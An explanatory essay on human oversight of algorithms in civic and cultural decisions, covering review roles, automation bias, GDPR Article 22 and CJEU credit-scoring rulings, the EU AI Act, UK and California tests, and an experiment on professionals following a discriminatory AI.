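# Human oversight of algorithms in cultural and civic decisions

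## What human oversight of an algorithm is, and why people ask for it

Human oversight of an algorithm means that a person monitors or reviews the algorithm's output and has some power to change or stop it. Public agencies, schools, election offices and online platforms use algorithms (step-by-step computer procedures, many of them learned from past data) to sort people, texts and applications. Lawmakers who worry about the results tend to ask for human oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found 41 policy documents that require or recommend it for the public sector alone.

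Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was denied federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. The check was wrong about her, and the error was discovered only because one person took the time to investigate the result. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) recounts the case, which it takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil.

Cases like hers go through five steps. A program collects data, then uses it to compute a score or a label, in her case a fail. A label that marks someone or something as needing attention is a flag, and a flag on a case that should not have one is a false positive. A reviewer then looks at the output and anything else on the screen. Next, a person or the software makes the decision. Afterwards, the person affected may appeal if they hear of the decision and have somewhere to appeal. The order can vary, and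 whoever caught the mistake about Taylor seems to have looked after the refusal. If nobody had looked, the refusal would have stood as the default outcome, which is what happens to a case if no person intervenes or replies.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a task that an organisation deliberately assigns to someone who has the understanding to see when to act and the control to do it. A signature on a form does not meet this definition. Oversight succeeds, by the paper's measure, if harms become rarer and less severe. In this sense, review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. Rubber-stamping is approving outputs without examining the case behind them.

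### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

The usual terms for the human's role come from the debate about military robots. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applies them to tax enforcement. With a human in the loop, the algorithm picks people to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, the system continuously sorts through financial data and issues recommendations or even court summonses by itself, and officials choose whether to act on them. With the human out of the loop, the machine does everything.

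It helps to define these roles slightly differently for decisions about posts, books and voters. When a social network uses a filter to find prohibited posts, a moderator in the loop approves each removal before it happens. A moderator on the loop watches the filter remove posts and steps in when something looks wrong. Someone over the loop decides what the filter is for and how cautious it should be, and reviews statistics such as error rates, complaints and differences between groups of users, without needing to see individual posts. This last role is close to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. It can reveal faults that a reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot detect, such as a filter removing twice as many posts in one dialect as in another.

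The positions also differ in what happens when the moderator does not act. Material marked by the filter stays up if the moderator is in the loop and comes down if the moderator is on the loop. In practice, a person who is formally in the loop but has a long queue and a one-click approval button may behave like someone on the loop.

### Decisions without an agreed right answer

Civic decisions determine a person's part in public life, such as whether they stay on the voter roll, whether their comment reaches officials in a public consultation, or whether they keep a public benefit. Cultural decisions, many of which are also civic, determine what people can read, see, say or study. Examples include which books a school library holds and which research gets public money.

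Errors in such decisions are hard to count. When the city of Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes, crews could check its predictions by digging. There is no comparable way to check whether a novel suits thirteen-year-olds. An error rate for a program that screens novels measures how often it disagrees with whoever labelled the test books, so people who reject that person's standard have no reason to accept the rate. Huq makes the general point using the example of software that evaluates teachers. Critics of the software say that no well-defined quantity captures what a teacher contributes, so there is nothing sound to train it on.

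Civic decisions vary more in how much they depend on judgement. A person's citizenship is a matter of fact, even if a database has it wrong, but deciding whether a grant serves the national interest takes judgement. A reviewer who disagrees with the algorithm about the grant has not, just by disagreeing, shown that the algorithm made a mistake.

### Five reasons for a human

The most common reason for human oversight is that algorithms make mistakes and a person may catch them. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give the example of police officers who review AI analyses of air passenger records before deciding whom to investigate, because the system gives only probabilities. They also note that the officers may rely on the system too much, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it.

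*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), a legal study of automated government decisions in the United States, describes benefit systems in Colorado, California and Texas whose programmers had mistranslated the law into code. Colorado's system, for instance, imposed income limits that federal law did not allow on Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer. Eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions, but the system still made up to 11,000 errors a month. State auditors found at least one error in 72 percent of the food stamp applications they sampled. Citron concludes that there is little practical difference between a system with such reviewers and one without. She attributes this to misplaced trust in computers, but that is probably only part of the explanation. She notes in footnotes that workers typed in fictitious data to get around the system's errors,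 and that officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. Some reviewers therefore saw the errors but could not change the rules that produced them.

People also ask for human oversight because those who write rules cannot foresee everyone's circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student has an undiagnosed disability or looks after siblings at home, and extends the deadlines. Citron makes a similar point using the legal distinction between rules, which fix the outcome for a given set of facts, and standards, which let an official weigh the facts. She argues that software can only apply rules, so agencies should not automate policies under which people can plead extenuating circumstances or an official "may" do something.

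I find no good reply to this argument where the law calls for judgement, but it has limits. Discretion also lets in an official's prejudices, as Citron and Green both acknowledge. It also helps only if the reviewer learns something that the algorithm did not have. The teacher helps because she talks to the student, whereas a reviewer who sees only the score and the fields that went into it has no other circumstances to consider.

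Another reason people ask for human oversight is due process, the legal principle that the state must follow a fair procedure before it takes something important from a person. Citron says its core elements are notice and an opportunity to be heard, and she shows how automation weakens both. Some of the systems she studied kept no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, so agencies could not explain it, and hearing officers tended to assume that the computer was right. In one case, a federal database listed the wrong man as owing $206,000 in child support, and he and his lawyer needed more than two months to convince the district attorney's office of the mistake. Citron proposes keeping audit trails that record every rule the system applied, training hearing officers in how computers fail, and requiring them to explain in detail why they relied on the output.

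Huq doubts that any of this requires a human decision. He points out that human decision makers can be as opaque as software, and that a criminal court is already a black box to a defendant without legal training. A person may also explain a complex algorithm less well than another program would. These are fair points about explanation, but they apply less to the other half of due process, the chance to supply a fact missing from the file, which is what the man with the child support debt needed.

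Another reason for human oversight is that someone should answer for the harm when a decision goes wrong. Corrêa and colleagues note that an AI system has no legal personality, cannot compensate a victim, and is not deterred by the prospect of punishment. A human overseer can pay compensation and can be deterred by the prospect of having to pay it.

But the overseer may be the wrong person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human can absorb the blame for a system over which he or she had little control. This protects the system, much as the crumple zone of a car protects the driver in a crash. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the core, and newspapers blamed human error. However, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank from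 which operators had to infer it stayed full throughout. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software drove, but the safety driver was the one who faced possible criminal charges.

Elish does not claim this always happens. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer, partly because the harm came to light slowly and investigators had traced the fault to software before the press took an interest. Her cases are physical accidents, and a clerk who confirms a list of flagged voters works under less pressure than a reactor operator. But the clerk is also the person closest to the error when it becomes public, and Green argues that oversight rules let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto such front-line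 staff.

The last reason is political. Danaher uses "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do in public decisions and what they can understand of them. He argues that legitimate procedures for coercive public decisions must allow people to participate in them and understand them. Because growing reliance on algorithms reduces both, he argues, it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions get better.

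Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where a program puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know the purpose of the arrangement, but none of them could find anything without the program. He argues that citizens need to know more than the purpose of an algorithm that picks out likely tax evaders, because people whom the state coerces must be able to scrutinise the factors the algorithm uses. Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures gave agencies power because of their expertise and flexibility, so an agency that automates these away undermines the case for its own authority.

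Danaher thinks a reviewer probably would not help. If the algorithm is too complex to interpret, the reviewer will not understand it either. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens must defer to them, and rule by experts replaces rule by algorithm. One objection is that people already defer to experts on tax law and drug safety without thinking the state illegitimate. Danaher accepts this but regards it as a compromise to tolerate and, if possible, overcome. Readers who are more comfortable deferring to experts than he is will find his first premise too demanding.

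### The case against

People are biased and inconsistent too. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai start from the documented errors of human officials and tell administrators to ask whether a tool would do better than the status quo. Sometimes it would. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine forecasts could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20 percent to 10. Danaher reports that the legal scholar Tal Zarsky suspects privileged majorities prefer human profilers because they can count on human bias to favour them. Danaher does not endorse this, since programmers can build the same biases into code. Researchers could compare judges with machines because they can count rearrests. No such test exists for library books, so the fallibility of human judgement there does not show that software is better.

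Then there is the damage a reviewer can do. An override, a reviewer's decision that departs from the algorithm's output, corrects some errors and creates others. Suppose an algorithm gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong. A reviewer catches 30 of these, which sounds impressive, but also overturns 40 of the 950 correct results. There are now 60 errors. In general, if the algorithm errs at rate *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct results, review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*. With the figures above, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about 3.2 percent of the correct results to be of any use. The better the algorithm, the smaller this allowance. (The sum treats all errors as equally bad. If wrongly striking a voter is much worse than wrongly keeping one, a reviewer who prevents the first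 at the price of more of the second may still be worth having.)

Reviewers are prone to two opposite biases. The first, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Citron takes her definition from the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who describe people using automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". She cites studies in which people followed automated decisions even when they suspected a malfunction, and she expects the problem to grow as workers who merely process data forget the rules they would need to check the computer. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from an AI system relied on it more over time and later missed even obvious errors. Huq,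 writing in 2020, saw no strong evidence of the bias with machine learning in particular, and later experiments have addressed that question directly.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. Flint may be an example. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city dropped its pipe-finding tool and went back to human choices, which found far fewer defective pipes. Danaher mentions another example from the human-computer chess teams of the early 2010s, where top players could be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. Aversion is easy to identify in chess because games have a clear result, but a librarian who keeps overruling a screening program may be showing aversion or may have a better idea of what a library is for.

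Huq goes further and denies that people have any general right to a human decision. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, meaning those taken without meaningful human involvement. But humans design every algorithm, choose its data and maintain it, so requiring *some* human involvement would add nothing new. Huq argues that, to mean anything, the right must require a human to exercise judgement after the algorithm has classified a particular person. He rejects four possible justifications for such a right. The first is accuracy, which fails because machines are often more accurate. The second is an individual's interest in taking part, which he also finds insufficient, and he notes that a hurried official's judgement may harm a person's dignity more than a program's. He finds no general justification in the third, the state's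 duty to give reasoned and individual decisions. The fourth is wider effects, such as concentrated power or complacent officials, which he thinks call for remedies like regular audits that do not depend on whether individuals choose to complain. He suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

Much of this seems right for fraud scores and database matches. But Huq concedes that machines are unsuited, now and for the foreseeable future, to decisions with an ethical or other normative element, and this matters a great deal for culture. He treats this as a technical limit rather than as anybody's right, but the practical result is much the same for a school board that wants software to judge which books are decent.

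### What needs a reviewer for every case

Attention to individual circumstances, where the law or the purpose of the decision calls for judgement, is the only one of the five reasons that plainly requires a person to look at each case. Even then, an agency could let software approve the easy applications and have people decide every refusal.

Different errors need different kinds of oversight. Colorado's errors were in the code, so one person with the authority to correct a rule would have done more good than any number of clerks checking results. Taylor's case involved an error about one woman, which an audit of totals would probably have missed but a reviewer or an appeal could have corrected. Due process requires notice and a usable record in every case, but a human hearing only for those who ask for one. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) propose roughly this combination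 for scoring systems, with regulators testing the system and individuals getting a meaningful chance to challenge a score that miscategorises them.

Responsibility belongs with whoever can change the system or switch it off, so adding low-level reviewers does little to establish responsibility and may do harm. If Danaher is right, legitimacy also depends mostly on the whole system, in particular on whether the public can find out which factors count and have a say in them. Green proposes settling such questions before an agency adopts an algorithm, through what he calls institutional oversight.

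Appeals are tempting because they take less work than reviewing every decision, but they depend on someone knowing there is a decision to appeal. A voter who learns at the polling station that she has been removed from the roll has found out too late for that election. A student can't object to the removal of a library book if she doesn't know it was removed.

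## What the law counts as meaningful human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

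The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. Suppose a housing office's software refuses applicants by itself, so the article applies. If the office then has a clerk press a button to confirm each refusal, it can argue that a human makes the decisions and that the article no longer applies, even though every applicant gets the same answer as before.

European data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines that human review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and they do not help an outsider find out what the reviewer actually did. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the required level of human involvement remains unclear and that it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a person really made a decision.

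Article 22 also covers only decisions about people. If a program takes a novel off a school's reading list, the decision is about a book, so Article 22 probably does not apply, even though every pupil at the school loses access to the novel. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, bars online platforms from deciding users' appeals solely by automated means.

### When a score is already a decision

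The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerns SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks and other clients.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. If this argument had succeeded, it would have left a very wide loophole, because any organisation could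 get its scores from another company and have its own staff sign the refusals.

The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself the decision, reading the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Everyone agreed that the scoring was automated profiling, and the referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a score plays such a "determining role", producing it is an automated decision about the person, and Article 22 forbids it unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court added that this is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

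The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score.

It is unclear how far the ruling reaches beyond cases like this, in which one company scores and another decides. A tax office that builds its own risk score for its own staff has both the score and the information behind it, so the gap is smaller. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment broadly, as applying whenever the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. This reading fits the Court's attention to what banks actually do and would close most of the loophole, but it would leave open how much influence is too much. A bank that follows the score in almost all cases is clearly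 too influenced by it, but the Court set no threshold that would settle the case of a clerk who departs from it one time in five.

A high rate of agreement between clerks and the score is also ambiguous. Clerks may follow the score because they never open the file, or because they read every file and find that the score is usually right. Only the first is rubber-stamping, but a test based on the score's influence does not easily distinguish between them.

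### What an explanation must contain

A second credit case, C-203/22, deals with what the affected person may find out. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. According to the judgment (reproduced on BAILII), Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and disclosed a score that indicated very good credit even though she had been refused. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received meaningful information, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough.

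An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that a woman whom a company had scored needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that share a value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

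The CJEU chose a different standard. Its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not learn anything from it. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

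This right belongs to the person affected, and a reviewer inside the organisation does not automatically get the same explanation. But an organisation that can tell an applicant which facts would have changed her result can also tell its own reviewer. The reviewer could then check those facts first, which is a better use of a few minutes than rereading the whole file.

### Five abilities under the AI Act

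The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's situation more directly. It distinguishes between the provider, who develops an AI system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its strictest ordinary duties concern "high-risk" systems. Many of these fall under Annex III, which lists uses in areas including education, credit scoring, public services, asylum and democratic processes. Laux and Ruschemeier report a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

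Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's official online edition, *Article 14*, lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a university admissions officer reviews a program's ranking of applicants.

The officer must be able to understand what the program can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. For example, she would need to know that its developer trained it mostly on domestic school certificates, and she would need a way to notice if applicants from one country suddenly all dropped to the bottom.

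The reviewer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article mentions no other bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier find somewhat arbitrary because reviewers may also have algorithm aversion. They suggest the choice may reflect a preference for occasional human errors over a shift of power to machines.

The officer must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could be a predicted grade, a position relative to other applicants or an estimated chance of finishing the degree. An officer who confuses these can misjudge the applicant even after reading everything on the screen.

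The reviewer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the program, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14 does not require proof that the program was wrong, which matters for decisions without an agreed right answer.

Finally, she must be able to intervene in the program's operation or stop it safely. For a ranking program, stopping safely would presumably mean holding back the rejection letters while someone checks the ranking. If the letters went out anyway, applicants would be rejected by default without anyone reviewing the decision.

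The Act goes further when a deployer uses AI to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 is mainly about how the provider builds the system. A provider could supply a clear manual, a well-designed screen and a working stop button, and the university could still tell the officer to get through 300 files by Friday. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the deployer's duties. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, suspend its use if they have reason to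 think it presents a serious risk, and tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about them. Otherwise they are free to organise their resources as they like, and the article sets no limit on a reviewer's caseload.

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late. Systems already in use by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also softened a general duty on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI,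 but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act assigns the duty about automation bias to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias. But the bias occurs in the deployer's office, as do many of its known causes, such as tiredness, workload, poor training and whether reviewers have to answer for the results. The provider controls the design of the screen and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty by simply telling reviewers that the bias exists.

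They propose reading the two articles together, so that "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 includes whatever a deployer can do to make its staff aware of automation bias. This reading is plausible, but a deployer could reply that Article 26, unlike Article 14, does not mention the bias.

Either duty would be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision does not show that a reviewer was biased, because careful reviewers can make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at what reviewers knew about the bias and use time stamps to see how quickly they approved each case.

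Even with good records, people may disagree about whether the reviewer made an error. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring program whose provider sets a fairness standard that requires the selection rate for a minority group to be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. The program picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which fails the standard. A reviewer might still reasonably consider the result fair, since the difference is one candidate. EU discrimination law, which depends more on context than on fixed percentages, would not hold her to the provider's figure. If she accepts the program's list, it is hard to say whether she was biased towards the machine or agreed with it.

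The Act also has a loophole in Article 6(3). A system for an Annex III use can escape the high-risk category if its provider judges, before putting it on the market, that it poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them, and that a system outside the high-risk category is also outside Article 14, which requires human oversight. A provider can therefore exempt a system from the oversight rules by claiming that a human is in charge. Providers must document their assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it.

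Complying with the AI Act would not settle whether a decision counts as automated under data protection law. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a trained reviewer who knows about automation bias may satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, while the decision still counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if it rests decisively on a score.

### The tests in Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since written a test of meaningful human involvement into it. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

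*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that human involvement is meaningful if a person has real influence on the outcome before it takes effect, with enough competence, discretion and authority to change it. Someone who applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate does not count. Nor do the people who designed the system, because they did their work long before anyone submitted an application. The ICO's test avoids the difficulty Huq raised, that humans are involved somewhere in every algorithm.

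Failing the test now has milder consequences. Under the old rule, organisations could not take significant decisions by machine alone except under specific conditions. Now they generally can, provided they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records. The regulator, the ICO, published its detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March 2026, and it was still a draft in June.

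The ICO's recruitment study applied this test to about 30 employers, most of whom believed that their software only supported decisions. The software typically gave each candidate a "fit" score, and hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose whom to take forward. The employers argued that this was meaningful human involvement, but the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

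In the ICO's illustration, a program marks job candidates red, amber or green, and a manager can open everyone's answers. Although she has been trained to review all the scores, she concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The red candidates have not had a human decision, as the green ones have, even though the same manager clicked the button for both. She had the information and apparently the authority to review the red files, but she lacked a reason, and perhaps the time, to open them.

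This test is strict because it applies to each decision separately, so an employer cannot pass it by showing that managers are careful on average. It also requires scrutiny where mistakes do most harm, since a manager who reads only the green files will notice a weak candidate whom the program overrated but never a strong one whom it marked red. The ICO lets employers either involve a human meaningfully in every candidate's case or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

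The recruitment study is also a reason to distrust surveys in which organisations report on themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites research in which 84 percent of AI adopters said they check automated outputs, 67 percent reported significant checking and 2 percent reported no oversight. It also cites a survey in which 1 percent of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and infers that the true figure is low because many systems keep a human involved. But the employers in the recruitment study also believed their systems kept a human involved, and most of them seem to have been wrong.

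California's privacy regulator defines the reviewer's role in more detail. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which includes any use of an output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses whose human involvement doesn't meet this standard must, among other things, give advance notice and in many cases let people opt out. These duties apply from 1 January 2027 to significant decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, education and healthcare.

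California's requirement to consider other information is useful because a reviewer who sees only the score has nothing to check it against. The ICO gives a similar example of good practice, in which a recruiter reviews every candidate's score and answers and also has their CVs. But California's rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover a state agency or public school board that automates its own decisions.

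### Green's two criticisms

Green sorted the 41 policies in his survey into three approaches. Twenty of them, all proposed or enacted laws, restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Others emphasize the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm. The most demanding require human input to be "meaningful". Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in some cases but requires meaningful human review of high-impact decisions.

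Green first argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expects of them. He notes that policymakers rarely cite evidence that human oversight protects anyone's rights, and that when they do cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually express reservations. He then argues that requiring oversight that does not work makes matters worse, because it gives governments a false sense of security about algorithms they should perhaps not use at all.

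Defenders of oversight can reply that the law has improved since he wrote in 2022. The British and Californian tests require more than a human's presence, and the CJEU found an automated decision even though a bank official had formally refused the loan. This reply works well for the confirm button at the housing office, because an ICO investigator could ask how often the clerk opened a file and reject the office's claim to have human review.

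Requiring meaningful review is a weaker answer to the claim about human ability. Green's survey included policies that required meaningful input, and he doubted those too. A reviewer may have every quality on California's list, try hard and still miss most of the algorithm's mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators would want to require anything so expensive.

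The milder British rule may help with Green's second criticism, perhaps unintentionally. A ban on automated decisions gives an organisation that wants to keep its software a strong reason to pretend that a human decides. If the law instead allows these decisions with safeguards, the organisation can admit that the software decides and offer people a way to contest the result. Some organisations will still prefer to pretend, because safeguards also cost money. The people affected also lose the protection of a general ban.

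None of these laws specifies how long a review should take. If a manager has four hours for 400 applications, she has 36 seconds for each, which is too little time to weigh a CV against a score, whatever her authority or training. A regulator could treat such a workload as evidence that the review was not meaningful, but it would have to rely on general words in the law like "support" or "competence".

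| Law | Information | Competence | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No rule for the reviewer; the affected person can get an explanation | Not in the article; the 2018 guidelines require it | Not in the article; the guidelines require it, but power on paper may not help if a score determines the outcome | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (Annex III uses, from 2 December 2027) | The system must let the reviewer understand its limits and interpret its output | Necessary competence and training; the system must enable awareness of automation bias | Necessary authority; ability to override the output and stop the system | No minimum; "necessary support" could include it |
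| UK GDPR, Article 22A, as the ICO reads it | Enough to consider whether the automated result is appropriate | Competence to alter the decision | Authority and discretion to alter the decision before it is applied | No minimum, but every person's case needs real consideration |
| California privacy regulations (businesses only) | The output and any other relevant information, which the reviewer must analyse | Knowledge of how to interpret and use the output | Authority to make or change the decision | Not specified |

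## Experiments on whether reviewers correct a flawed algorithm

A reviewer can add more errors than she removes, as the earlier example of 1,000 cases showed. If *e* is again the algorithm's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *s* the share of its correct results that she spoils, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

where the first part is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. If the algorithm is wrong in 5 percent of cases and she corrects 40 percent of its errors, the ones she misses come to 3 percent of all cases. If she also spoils 3 percent of the correct results, she adds 2.85 percent, and the total is 5.85 percent, which is worse than no review at all. If she spoils only 1 percent of them, the total falls to 3.95 percent. She breaks even at about 2.1 percent.

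For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer who wrongly overrides 3 percent of the correct results makes 20 good overrides and 28 or 29 bad ones. Her review adds errors, but she will seem to be doing well if her employer counts only the mistakes she caught.

To measure both rates, researchers must know the right answer in every case. They can arrange this in a laboratory, and court records come close to providing it for bail decisions, but researchers studying college admissions have to measure something else.

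### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI after being warned that it could lead them to discriminate. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 people who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany.

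The researchers paid 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality.

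Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, from two minuses to two pluses, and the professionals could ignore the grades. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

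The researchers told people with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told people with the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate. Everyone who had an AI also saw a table of its preferences. The table for the generic AI listed gender as highly important and men as the preferred type. The generic AI also favoured Germans, though less strongly.

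The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The advice also did not help them choose better applicants, although on average they would have earned more by always following it.

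| Average result per applicant | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid, applicant the lender chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid, applicant the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums done, applicant the recruiter chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums done, applicant the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women, whose chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man was about 4 percentage points better than even. The fair AI removed this preference. The team's two publications differ on how the generic AI affected women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that it produced discrimination against women. In the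 longer report's detailed analysis, the preference for women shrank overall and reversed among male professionals. Both publications report that the generic AI moved choices against Italians.

The professionals also brought their own biases. The researchers asked them beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their choices about as much with an AI as without one. German professionals who had the fair AI still tended to pass over Italians. In terms of the formula, they were spoiling results that had been free of that bias.

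Many participants seem not to have absorbed the warning or cared about it. Afterwards, people with the generic AI rated its fairness about the same as people with the fair AI rated theirs. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it, which is another reason to distrust surveys in which reviewers describe their own checking.

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants. The interviewees mostly saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They thought they were better than an AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

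Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the low rate of agreement, but it makes the main result harder to interpret, because people who largely ignore two advisers will follow both equally, whatever they think of each.

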